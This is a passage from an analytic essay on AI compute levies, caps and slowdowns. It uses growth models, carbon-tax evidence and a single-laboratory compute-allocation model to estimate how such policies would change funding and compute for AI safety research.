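If pay doesn't change, the levy makes research 4% more expensive for a safety programme that spends 60% of a fixed budget on staff. If σ is 0.3 and e_L is 0.5, lower pay saves the programme 4.3%, so it can do about as much research as before. If σ is 2.5, higher pay adds 1.6% to its costs, for a total increase of 5.6%. Uncertainty about σ also matters for organisations that use almost no compute. A theory group that spends its whole budget on salaries would not pay the levy, but its costs could fall by 7% or rise by nearly 3%.

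All of this assumes that capability researchers can do safety work. Many can do part of it. Engineers who train large models have skills that interpretability teams and teams running training experiments need, but theoretical alignment research requires a different background. Some researchers would also leave the field rather than work on safety, and a laboratory may keep people it has less work for so that rivals cannot hire them.

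Lower pay at frontier laboratories would also do little for non-profit groups that pay far less. If a laboratory offers $800,000 and a non-profit offers $200,000, the laboratory's offer would still be more than $540,000 higher after a 7.2% fall. Safety teams inside the laboratories would benefit most, because they compete with capability teams on similar terms.

Pay for new staff can change within months. Existing staff's salaries rarely fall, but AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares, which lose value if a levy lowers the company's value. The number of trained researchers takes years to change. Romer, in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, criticised US policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities could train enough of them. Safety funders have the same problem if they all raise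 their budgets at once. Releasing people from capability research would supply trained staff much sooner than new degree programmes could.

### Laboratory revenue and donors' wealth

A levy that slows the improvement of models also slows revenue growth. Anthropic earned 14 times as much in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. At that growth rate, a one-month delay lowers revenue at any given date by about 20%. If revenue merely tripled each year, the same delay would lower it by about 9%. The company still reaches each level of revenue a month later, but it has less to spend on research in the meantime.

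This calculation probably overstates the effect, because part of Anthropic's growth came from customers adopting models that already existed. If the levy delays every developer equally, customers also have no better model to switch to.

A compute levy can reduce a company's share value by a larger percentage than it takes from revenue. Suppose investors expect a company to spend half its revenue on compute in the long run and keep a quarter as profit. A permanent 10% levy on all its compute costs 5% of revenue, which is a fifth of profit. If the company can neither raise its prices nor use less compute, its value falls by about a fifth. If customers bear half the levy through higher prices and keep buying as much, its value falls by about a tenth.

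A levy could reduce developers' profits less if they are racing for a fixed prize. In the earlier two-developer example, the levy mostly replaced money that the developers would have spent trying to beat each other, so their profits fell little.

Safety research outside the laboratories depends on share values through its donors, several of whom hold large stakes in AI companies.

- The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held about 26% of the company in October 2025, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI.
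- Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, as Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026. Most of that wealth is presumably in Anthropic shares.
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for AI safety.
- Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, a large funder of safety research that used the name Open Philanthropy until 2025. Moskovitz invested in the same Anthropic round. He made much of his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, now Meta, which owns a great many AI chips.

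If a donor holds 80% of their wealth in AI shares and gives away a fixed fraction of their total wealth each year, a 20% fall in the price of those shares reduces their giving by 16%. For a non-profit that relies on such donors, the lost donations would far outweigh a 1.2% saving from cheaper chips. Donors who hold shares in chip makers would also lose, since suppliers bear part of the levy.

When donors lose wealth, grant recipients can quickly lose funding, as two events in 2022 showed, although neither was related to AI policy. Open Philanthropy cut its planned funding for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million, partly because its donors' assets had lost value. In November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder's Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million in grants by September, including many for AI safety, stopped operating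 within days.

A levy would rarely have such an abrupt effect. Foundations often smooth their spending over several years, and some donors have committed fixed sums. AI shares may also keep rising after a levy, but more slowly, in which case donations would grow less than they otherwise would have and no recipient would see a cut. Founders who expect their shares to gain value may delay selling them and donating the proceeds. A levy that made future gains less likely could lead them to give some of that money sooner.

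### Growth in the GATE model

AI can also raise the income from which companies, governments and donors pay for research. GATE represents this as a loop with four steps.

1. Society invests in chips and in research on hardware and software. The result is effective compute, which is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms.
2. More effective compute makes it possible to train larger models and run more copies of them.
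3. Those models take over a growing share of the tasks that people do. The share rises with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase automates about the same additional fraction of tasks.
4. Automation raises output, and society reinvests part of it in AI.

A levy acts at the first step. Suppose it reduces the world's effective compute by 15% at every date. If going from the first significant automation to full automation takes four tenfold increases in compute, the automated share of tasks is at most 1.8 percentage points lower at any date. The earlier estimates of growth in chips and algorithms imply that effective compute grows roughly tenfold each year, so the levy delays automation by a little under four weeks. Lower output then leaves less to reinvest, so the gap grows somewhat over time.

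The published model can't simulate such a levy directly. In it, an imaginary planner chooses investments to maximise the value of people's consumption, so there are no competing companies to tax. The economist Ben Golub made this criticism in a review for Epoch AI. He suggested including investment taxes and subsidies, which would be easy to add and could have large effects on the timing of automation.

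The closest thing to a levy is an optional setting called the R&D wedge, which makes the planner undervalue research on hardware and software. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, set the wedge to 10, so the planner counted only a tenth of each research investment. Total AI investment in the first year barely changed. When they also made the planner uncertain whether AI could ever automate more than 30% of tasks, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%.

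Taken literally, this would mean that a levy hardly reduces AI investment, because the expected gains are so large. The world pays about $50 trillion a year in wages, and full automation would capture much of that value. But this feature also leads to the model's least believable result, which is that the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion under the default settings. That is 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Real investors are evidently far more cautious than the model's planner, and a levy could discourage them more. Potlogea and Ho list fear of future regulation and punitive taxes among the possible reasons for the difference.

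The default growth forecasts are just as extreme, with world output growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely". Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Even when the model includes the research wedge, uncertain investors and workers who can't move to new tasks, growth is still 12% a year when 40% of tasks are automated.

Critics disagree about whether the model's estimates are too high or too low. Some economists object that it leaves out the slow spread of new technology, the robots needed for manual work and the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers think it is too conservative because it excludes rapid software improvement without more chips and any growth in productivity beyond automation. Golub also questioned the model's fixed value for how well AI can replace people, since that value will probably change as AI improves. Epoch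 AI says the model is useful for broad patterns but warns that its numbers are much less reliable.

GATE has no safety research sector. Its state variables are labour, ordinary capital, chips, the largest training run, the efficiency of hardware and software, and total effective compute. AI causes no accidents in the model, so the planner has no reason to pay for safety. Golub pointed out that companies ignore some of the harm their research may do, and that slower development could therefore be good for society. GATE can support the claim that a levy lowers future income, but the effect on safety research depends on how much of that income people would spend on it.

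### Whether richer societies buy more safety

The argument that growth leads societies to spend more on safety rests on the falling value of extra consumption. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first, but an extra year of life doesn't lose value in the same way. Hall and Jones (2007) used this difference to explain why health care takes a rising share of spending as people get richer. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) extended the idea to technologies that can kill as well as save lives. Under standard assumptions about preferences, the value of life can rise faster than consumption, and a society may then choose slower growth in exchange for safety.

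Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied this reasoning to human extinction in 2020. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the formula from his model, in which the danger rises with consumption and falls with the production of safety goods. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that new technology, not consumption, probably drives the most worrying risks, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*. A later version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, makes technology the source of the danger:

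C = Ax

δ = δ₀ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume, and x is the fraction they consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The annual risk of catastrophe is δ, and δ₀ is a constant. The exponent β must be larger than α, because otherwise a society couldn't reduce the risk even by keeping consumption constant and devoting all the gains from new technology to safety.

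A planner chooses x each year by comparing the value of a little more consumption with that of a little less risk. While people are poor, they consume everything and the risk rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, they give up a growing fraction of potential consumption, and the risk can fall. The researchers call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

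Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to 1/2^γ of its earlier level. Long-term survival is possible in this model only if γ is greater than 1, which means that doubling consumption more than halves the value of an extra dollar. The researchers use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics, so each doubling reduces the value to about 35% of its earlier level. If γ is 1 or less, people never give up enough consumption, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

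Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation gives little reason to expect that growth will soon fund more safety research. It begins in 1949, and the planner gives up nothing for safety until about a century later, so the next 20 years of growth would add nothing to safety spending. They call this late start potentially unappealing and note that a small change to the risk formula would make safety spending begin earlier. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65%. By the same arithmetic, a one-month delay would lower it by about 0.005 points.

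A compute levy wouldn't necessarily have even this small drawback, because the result concerns a change in the speed of all technology at once, while a levy slows one technology that may be unusually dangerous. In the paper's own counterexample, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of growth, and faster technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. So growth helps only if richer people spend more on safety, or if new technology itself reduces the danger.

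The effect of faster growth on total risk also depends on whether danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If powerful AI systems pose a risk for every month that they exist, moving quickly to a safer stage reduces the total. If each new system poses a one-off risk, going faster only brings the same risks forward. The newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), finds that total risk is typically lowest when the rate of technological growth is positive, and that this rate may be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds the exception that if doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the danger per year, faster growth increases the risk from those experiments.

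Commentators have applied the argument to AI policy with fewer qualifications. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, concludes that slowing AI may be the biggest risk, though it also mentions that Jones reached a more cautious conclusion about AI in 2024.

A serious problem for this view is that the wealth effect is slow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reuses the AI Futures Project's scenario of a 75% risk of catastrophe over 18 months. That is an annual risk rate about 900 times the 0.1% that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for the present. At ordinary growth of 2% a year, the world becomes 3% richer in 18 months. If safety spending rose twice as fast as income, it would grow by 6%. At 20% growth, as in GATE, the world would become 31% richer, but by then AI would be doing a large share of human work, and much of the dangerous development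 would be over.

Safety spending is also too small to be limited by income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. They consider this a large underestimate of what society gives up for safety, because it leaves out spending that also serves other purposes and the cost of regulation. But even 100 times that amount would be about 0.01 per cent of world output. *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that current work on AI safety is too small for the danger.

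At that scale, priorities affect safety funding far more than income does. Even if safety spending grew twice as fast as income, a 2% rise in world income would add only $4 million to a $100 million safety budget. A single large developer would add far more by raising safety's share of its research compute from 6% to 7%. Competition can also keep safety spending low even in a rich world. A participant in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that the fear of being conquered or overtaken can lead countries to spend on war and dangerous technology at any level of consumption.

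## What carbon taxes did to research

Governments have taxed carbon since the early 1990s, and economists have used the results to study how a tax on a harmful activity changes research. A carbon tax charges companies for the carbon dioxide they release by burning fossil fuels. Emissions trading has a similar effect, because companies must hold a permit with a market price for each tonne they emit. Both make clean energy more competitive, which gives companies a reason to do more research on it. The effect on total research depends on how much other research this displaces.

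A carbon tax applies to burning fuel, and fuel is a tiny part of a research department's costs. The tax can therefore reduce total research only indirectly, through prices, incomes and competition for researchers. A compute levy would have these indirect effects too, but it would also make research itself more expensive. Evidence from carbon taxes can show whether research moves between fields and which fields lose it, but not how strongly a laboratory cuts its research when its own costs rise (the cost response, η).

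### How a carbon tax can reduce total research

*Induced technological change and the attractiveness of CO2 abatement policies* (Goulder and Schneider, 1999) models a whole economy in which companies decide how much research to do based on the profit they expect from it. A carbon tax makes fossil fuels more expensive, so makers of alternative energy can earn more from an improvement and do more research, which economists call "induced" research. *Induced technological change and climate policy* (Goulder, 2004) explains why other industries may do less. Coal companies expect a smaller market. Households have less to spend, so even textile and software companies gain less from better products. And when energy companies hire more engineers and buy more laboratory equipment, both become more expensive for everyone else.

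Goulder and Schneider conclude that a carbon tax doesn't necessarily speed up technological progress in the economy as a whole. A study that covers only the industries where research increases can seriously underestimate what the tax costs.

The effect of a carbon tax on research depends largely on whether researchers can change fields. In an economy with 100 researchers, for example, a tax might lead alternative-energy companies to hire six more and fossil-fuel companies to dismiss four.

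| | Alternative energy | Fossil fuels | Other industries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 10 | 15 | 75 | 100 |
| Fixed number of researchers, who can all change fields | 16 | 11 | 73 | 100 |
| Fixed number, but fossil-fuel specialists can't change fields | 16 | 11 | 69 | 96 |
| New researchers available, fossil-fuel specialists can't change fields | 16 | 11 | 75 | 102 |

The example leaves out the fall in household incomes, which would reduce research in other industries further.

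Output can fall even if the number of researchers doesn't, because research is worth more in some fields than in others, and earlier subsidies affect these differences. Suppose a government has subsidised alternative energy so generously that companies have already used up their best ideas. Another $1 million of research there might add $1.5 million to output, apart from any benefit to the climate, while the same money would add $2 million in software. Moving $1 million from software to alternative energy would then reduce output by $500,000. If the government had neglected alternative energy instead, the same move could raise output. This is why the cost of a carbon tax in Goulder and Schneider's model depends heavily on how well the research market worked before the tax.

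The research that a carbon tax induces makes a given cut in emissions cheaper but a given tax rate more costly, before counting the environmental benefits. For example, a tax might cut emissions by 10 units at a cost of $100 million without this research, and by 15 units at a cost of $130 million with it, which is 13% less per unit. In Goulder and Schneider's simulations of the United States, induced research lowered the cost of reaching a given emissions target by about 10–15%.

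*Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions*, part of a 2001 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, describes very different views on whether policy can induce new technology without taking resources from other uses. A central point of disagreement is how much other research is displaced.

### What displaced research costs

In one of the economist William Nordhaus's climate models, total research is fixed, so every dollar of new energy research displaces a dollar of other research. *ENTICE* (Popp 2004) extends DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy, so that a carbon tax can increase energy research, and assumes that half of the new energy research displaces other research.

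Society gains about four times as much from a dollar of research as from a dollar of ordinary investment, so ENTICE subtracts $4 of investment for every dollar of other research that energy research displaces. If half of new energy research spending displaces other research, $1 of energy research costs society $3 ($1 for the research itself and $2 in lost investment). The cost would be $1 with no displacement and $5 with complete displacement.

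A model that ignores the research induced by a carbon tax overstates the cost of the best tax by 8.3% in the central case. The benefit of induced research would be roughly five times larger if it displaced no other research, and about four-fifths smaller if displacement were complete. The assumed level of displacement matters more than almost anything else in the model, and in 2004 little evidence supported any particular value.

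Popp later looked for that evidence with Richard Newell. Their paper *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* reports signs of displacement in industries that do energy research, but none in others. In their summary for VoxEU, they are more cautious about the first group because the industry data were too weak for a firm conclusion. They therefore examined patents held by large car and energy companies, and found that companies with more alternative-energy patents filed fewer of other kinds. The likely reason was a change in what was profitable, not a shortage of money. For example, an oil company that expects to sell less petrol has less reason to improve its refineries.

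If a company gives up refinery research because refineries have become less profitable, society loses less than Popp assumes in ENTICE. Later patents also cited alternative-energy patents more than the companies' other patents, which suggests they were more useful to other inventors. Popp's central assumption may therefore be too pessimistic. But a laboratory that loses money to a compute levy does face a financial constraint, and the studies of energy companies provide little evidence about that.

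### When a temporary tax is enough

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, asked whether a government must keep a carbon tax for ever or can remove it once research has moved. In their model, the economy combines clean and dirty goods:

Y = [Y_c^((ε−1)/ε) + Y_d^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Y_c and Y_d are the amounts of the clean and dirty goods, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between them.

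Scientists work on the good whose improvement would earn more. Those earnings are higher when the good has a high price, a large market and an advanced technology to build on. If ε is above 1, the more advanced technology attracts the scientists, because customers readily switch to the better and cheaper good. Dirty technology starts ahead, so without a policy it gets further ahead. A carbon tax and a research subsidy can move scientists to clean technology. Once clean technology is the more advanced of the two, scientists keep working on it because it is more profitable, and the government can end the tax and the subsidy.

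Pollution doesn't necessarily fall, because a richer economy may still buy more of the dirty good. Once clean technology is far ahead and all research has moved there, each 1% improvement changes dirty production by

1 − ε(1−α) per cent

where α is the share of machines in production, which the model sets at a third. The result is zero when ε is 1.5.

| Elasticity between clean and dirty goods (ε) | Technology that attracts scientists without a policy | Dirty production after a 1% clean improvement | What prevents a disaster |
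|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | The less advanced one | The economy needs both goods, so it grows with output | Only an end to economic growth |
| 1.2 | The more advanced one | +0.2% | A permanent policy |
| 3 | The more advanced one | −1% | A temporary policy |

Chris Papageorgiou and two colleagues estimated in 2017, from data on 26 countries, that the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy was about 2 in electricity generation and close to 3 in other industries. Both are above 1.5, which makes a temporary tax more likely to work. In the model, even small obstacles to scientists changing fields make the transition harder and raise the risk of disaster, and the government then needs a higher carbon tax.

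This elasticity, ε, comes from the same kind of formula as the σ of the earlier sections, but it describes substitution between the products customers buy, while σ describes substitution between a laboratory's research inputs. A laboratory with a high σ could replace most of its chips with people and still build the same kind of model, leaving customers no safer product to switch to. Estimates of σ therefore don't show whether a temporary compute levy would redirect AI research permanently.

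Carbon taxes alone are also an expensive way to redirect research. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies, because a tax used alone to redirect research as well as cut current emissions would have to be higher than cutting current emissions justifies. Delay is costly too, because dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime and clean technology then needs longer to catch up.

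### Evidence from cars and European factories

Companies change the direction of their research when energy prices change. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous) reviews a large body of evidence for this. The best-known study, *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion and colleagues, 2016), follows car-industry patents across 80 countries over several decades. It classifies patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean, and those on the internal combustion engine as dirty. Car companies sell in different countries, so each faces a different average fuel price. This let the researchers compare companies exposed to different changes in tax-inclusive fuel prices in the same year.

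A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Total patenting can still fall, because most companies start with many more dirty patents than clean ones. A company that would have filed 25 clean and 75 dirty patents would file about 27.5 and 70.5, or 2% fewer in all. The total falls for any company with more than about 1.7 dirty patents for each clean one. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, so this calculation doesn't show that research spending fell by the same amount.

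Companies with a history of clean patents filed more of them later, and so did companies near other clean inventors. This fits the theory that an established technology attracts further research. In a simulation, a fuel price about 40% above its 2005 level let the stock of clean knowledge overtake the dirty stock after 15 years.

The European Union's emissions trading system, launched in 2005, provides a more direct test of displaced research. It covers industrial sites above a certain size, such as combustion plants with a capacity of more than 20 megawatts. Two companies can therefore be similar in size, industry and patent history even though only one has a site large enough to need permits. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) matched more than 3,000 regulated companies with similar unregulated ones and compared how their patenting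 changed after 2005.

The regulated companies increased their low-carbon patenting by up to 10%. To test for displacement, Calel and Dechezleprêtre made the same comparison for all other patents and found no sign that regulated companies had reduced them. Patenting among companies outside the system did not change either. A 2020 study by Calel found that regulated British companies had also increased their research spending. This finding is better evidence about research budgets than patent counts are, and it contradicts the simple claim that taxing a harmful input lowers research.

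These results don't refute Goulder and Schneider, however. The system raised total low-carbon patenting in Europe by only about 1%, because most low-carbon inventors work for companies it doesn't regulate. If low-carbon patents are 5% of all patents, the extra research was about 0.05% of the total. Such a small increase in demand for researchers would hardly affect their pay, so other industries would have lost little research. The test can detect whether low-carbon research displaces other research within a company, but it has almost no power to detect a shortage of researchers in the wider economy.

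Two more recent studies suggest that a lasting change of direction is harder to achieve. Eugenie Dugoua and Todd Gerarden followed individual inventors of clean electricity technology and found that, when natural gas became more expensive, most of the additional patents came from people already working in the field, while newcomers responded much less. Money alone is slow to create new specialists, so the real world is closer to the restricted cases in the researcher example than to the one with free movement.

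The other study is about the American shale gas boom, which made gas cheap from about 2009. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and two colleagues found that patenting in renewable electricity then fell relative to patenting in fossil-fuel electricity. Clean technology had evidently not advanced far enough to keep its share of research when gas became cheap. A government that removes a tax too early risks the same reversal.

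### Why safety research differs from clean energy

A carbon tax helps solar power because customers can buy solar electricity instead of electricity from coal. But almost nobody buys safety research instead of an AI model. Developers usually build the results of safety research into the model, so safety and capability are parts of one product.

Under a compute levy, the closest equivalent of a solar panel is a training method that needs less compute. Expensive fuel led car companies to develop vehicles that use less of it, and expensive compute would give AI developers a similar reason to look for more efficient algorithms, which is a form of capability research. If they succeed, the levy slows AI development less each year, and smaller developers can use the new methods too. Carbon taxes don't have this problem, since a car that burns less petrol also emits less carbon dioxide, whereas an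 AI model that needs less compute isn't necessarily less dangerous.

Safety work mostly adds value to a model, so its commercial return tends to rise and fall with the model's sales. Suppose a developer sells $1 billion of access to a model, and more reliable behaviour would raise sales by 10%, or $100 million. If a compute tax makes the model less capable and sales drop to $900 million, the same safety work earns only $90 million. A carbon tax has the opposite effect on a solar company, whose sales grow when coal becomes more expensive.

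There is some incentive in the other direction when two parts of a product are both essential, because the weaker part limits the value of the whole and improving it is most profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues model this as the case where ε is below 1. A bank that can't trust an AI agent with its accounts won't pay for a more capable agent, so a developer that wants the bank's business has to work on control and reliability. But this incentive comes from capability getting ahead of safety, so a levy that slows capability would weaken it. Customers also pay mainly for protection against harms to themselves, which leaves out much of the danger to everyone else.

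Some safety work could gain from a levy because it improves a model with little compute. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, using people's ratings of their answers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original model with 175 billion. For the largest version, this extra training took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. If large training runs became more expensive, developers would have more reason to pay for work of this kind. They would have no such reason to pay for tests that might delay a release, or for theoretical research on systems that don't exist yet.

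The competition for researchers carries over more directly from energy to AI. It may be more severe in AI, because few people have experience of frontier research, whereas energy companies can recruit from many branches of engineering. By analogy, Dugoua and Gerarden's results also suggest that a shift in profits would mainly lead existing safety researchers to do more, and that few capability researchers would join them. This is a guess, because machine-learning engineers may find it easier to change topics than combustion engineers do.

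Advance notice would probably work differently for a compute tax than for a carbon tax. Goulder reports a simulation in which announcing a carbon tax of $25 per tonne ten years ahead cut its economic cost by about a third, because companies had time to develop alternatives. If a compute tax applied to training, AI developers could use the time to do large training runs before it took effect. A tax on owning chips would give them less reason to hurry, because they would keep paying it for as long as they had the chips.

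A rule could make safety more like clean energy by taxing only some models. If developers paid a charge on every model that failed an independent safety test, models that passed would become cheaper by comparison, and customers could switch to them. The elasticity of substitution between products (ε) could be high, because many business customers can change their AI supplier quickly. If ε exceeded 1 and safer models came to dominate the market, research on them might remain profitable after the charge ended. A charge on compute alone would not create this advantage, since developers would pay it on safe and unsafe models alike. Any research it moved towards safety would probably move back once the charge ended.

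## Slowdowns and caps: where freed compute and staff go

Unlike a levy, which makes compute more expensive but allows any use, a cap forbids some uses without changing the price. The developer is left with chips and staff that it has already paid for but can't use as planned. A voluntary slowdown has the same effect. Safety research may get all of these resources or none of them, and it can lose some of its own if the rule also stops safety experiments.

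### One laboratory, three uses of compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan models this choice for a single laboratory over the same 18-month takeoff period as the earlier racing model. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period. At full speed the laboratory puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers.

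Gan tracks progress with a "research clock", which counts accumulated research capacity instead of months. Research capacity rises with the square root of compute. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every twelve. A laboratory with a constant research share x finishes in month T, where

√(x/0.5) × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83

The right side is the total research that the takeoff period requires. Suppose a cap halves the research share to 25%.

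1. The laboratory accumulates research at 1/√2, or 71%, of its earlier pace, so the term in brackets has to reach 1.83 × 1.41 = 2.59.
2. 2^(T/12) is therefore 3.59.
3. T is 22.1 months, which gives the 4.1-month delay mentioned earlier.

The danger in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the monthly danger of having a model of that capability in use, and the second is the one-off danger of training a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger at every later level of capability. If s is safety's share of compute, S grows each month by

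0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)]

Safety research takes eight months to halve the danger with 5% of compute and 2.9 months with all of it, so twenty times the share makes learning less than three times as fast.

The next table applies these equations to the cap that halves capability research.

| Where the freed 25% of compute goes | Safety's share of compute | Completion | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
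| No cap | 5% | Month 18 | 75% |
| To customers | 5% | Month 22.1 | 66% |
| To safety research | 30% | Month 22.1 | 29% |

The delay is the same in both capped cases, but risk falls five times as much when the freed chips go to safety research as when they go to customers. Risk still falls in the second case because the existing safety programme has more time before each new level of capability, though longer exposure to each model cancels part of that gain.

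These probabilities follow from assumed inputs, including the 18 months and the 75%. Gan chose the 0.086, based on a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75% to 40%. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The 29% therefore depends on the assumption that safety research is about as productive as the Project believes, and isn't evidence for that belief.

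### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

A regulator who wants more compute for safety can also take it from customers. Gan limits customers' loss with a "service budget", which in the main case is 11.5% of the value they would receive during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. The value of service rises with the square root of customers' compute, multiplied by model quality.

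With this budget, the regulator can cut the share of compute serving customers from 45% to 35% and raise the share for safety research from 5% to almost 15%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The probability falls further, to 51%, if the laboratory starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and reduces that share to 5% by the halfway point in capability. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead, the same kind of policy lowers it to 14%. Early safety research is more valuable because its findings reduce all later risks. Customers also lose less early on, because the models are weaker and the laboratory has fewer chips.

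Taking the compute from capability research slows development and gives safety research more time, so in the main case each percentage point taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than a point taken from customers. But customers wait longer for better models and for the freed research chips, so which source is better depends on how many of those chips customers can use.

| Source of the extra safety compute | Reduction in danger per unit of lost service |
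|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers get 95% of compute after completion | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers get 45% of compute after completion | 0.111 |

The two sources are equally good when customers get 63.5% of compute after completion. If they get more than that, delay costs them a lot, and taking compute from customers is the cheaper way to pay for safety. If they get less, capability research is the cheaper source. (This threshold is separate from the earlier one of 64%, which concerns the share of compute used for research.)

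According to Anthropic's prospectus, demand for the company's compute has historically exceeded supply, which suggests customers would use the freed chips. But Anthropic also warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, a risk that could apply to chips installed for training.

The 63.5% threshold is sensitive to how quickly additional service loses value. If value rises with the fourth root of service instead of the square root, the threshold exceeds 100%, so capability research is always the better source of compute. If value rises with the three-quarters power, the threshold drops to 43%, and customers are the better source even if they can use none of the freed chips. Gan cites estimates that a 1% higher price for tokens reduces purchases by slightly more than 1% in the short run. In the model, this implies that extra service loses value very quickly, which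 favours taking compute from capability research. But customers may respond more strongly to prices over several years.

A larger safety programme also strengthens the case for taking compute from capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have little compute left. Once the service budget exceeds about 30%, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers would get 95% of compute after completion.

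### Chips the laboratory hasn't bought yet

Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months whatever the regulator does. The model can therefore show how a developer divides its compute, but not whether a cap shrinks the developer's budget.

Gan makes this assumption because developers order compute long before they use it. Anthropic, for example, obtains most of its compute through multi-year commitments. A laboratory that couldn't use its freed chips would eventually build less, but Gan argues that development would finish before then, within 30 months of the start, with or without the rule, so the comparison wouldn't change.

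The argument works for chips under contract but is weaker for the rest. If compute doubles every six months, it grows eightfold in 18 months, so seven eighths of the chips in use at the end are installed during that time. Some would already be on order under long contracts like Anthropic's. But a lab growing this fast has to keep signing new contracts, and it might sign fewer once a cap limits what it can do with the chips.

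Suppose the cap leads the laboratory to slow its purchases, so that compute doubles every nine months. After 18 months the laboratory has four times its initial compute instead of eight times. Halving the research share then delays completion by eight months, about twice as long as before. A safety team with a fixed 5% share also has half the chips it would otherwise have. This loss wouldn't appear in Gan's main model, because safety learning in it depends on the share of compute, not the amount.

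The research budget could also grow. A developer with customers waiting could use the freed chips to serve them and spend the revenue on more compute. Over several years, however, slower improvement in its models would hold back sales. A cap could therefore raise the research budget in the first year and lower it later. Gan's model contains no prices, so it can't be used to estimate either effect.

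### Which caps free compute for safety

A cap on individual training runs frees few chips, because final training runs use only a small part of research compute. A developer with 100 units of research compute might use about 10 for final runs, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024, and 6 for safety. A rule that halves the compute for final runs would free 5 units. Giving all 5 to safety research would nearly double its compute, but the developer may instead use them for other capability experiments, which the rule doesn't restrict.

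For this reason, the blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a cap on training runs alone doesn't directly control the speed of algorithmic progress. He adds that some methods work only at large scale. For example, models as small as GPT-2 couldn't have learned to reason usefully no matter how many experiments OpenAI ran on them. A cap on training runs may therefore slow capability research by more than those runs' small share of compute suggests, and it could also block safety experiments that need large models.

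His own proposal would limit the total compute each company may use for research and development in a year. Below that limit, companies would pay a tax whose rate rises with the amount of compute they use, and the tax would start at a level of use high enough to spare small companies. A separate limit on single training runs would prevent a company from putting its whole allowance into one enormous model. Regulators could adjust the tax and both limits as evidence about the danger changes.

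The first layer doesn't exempt safety research. Under his definition, compute counts as research if the company controls it and the results benefit research in some way, which would cover most safety work inside a lab. Safety and capability teams would then compete for the same allowance. The earlier developer had 94 units of capability research and 6 of safety. A limit of 84 units on all research would leave safety with about 5 units if its share stayed at 6%, and none if it got only what capability research left over. When the limit applied to capability research alone, safety could get up to 16.

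To encourage safety work, felipecalerof would raise the limit for companies with an approved safety case, a documented argument that they can manage the risks of faster progress. This would give companies a commercial reason to fund safety research, but mainly research that helps win approval, such as evaluations and monitoring. Theoretical research would gain little. Successful safety research would also allow companies to do more capability research, so the slowdown would weaken as safety improved.

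Companies could avoid such a limit by labeling research compute as compute used to serve customers, or by splitting into separate legal entities. An inspector could check a company's figures by subtracting the compute used to serve customers from all the compute it owns, but this works only if the company reports the customer share honestly. A per-company limit would also bind only the leading companies and let others catch up.

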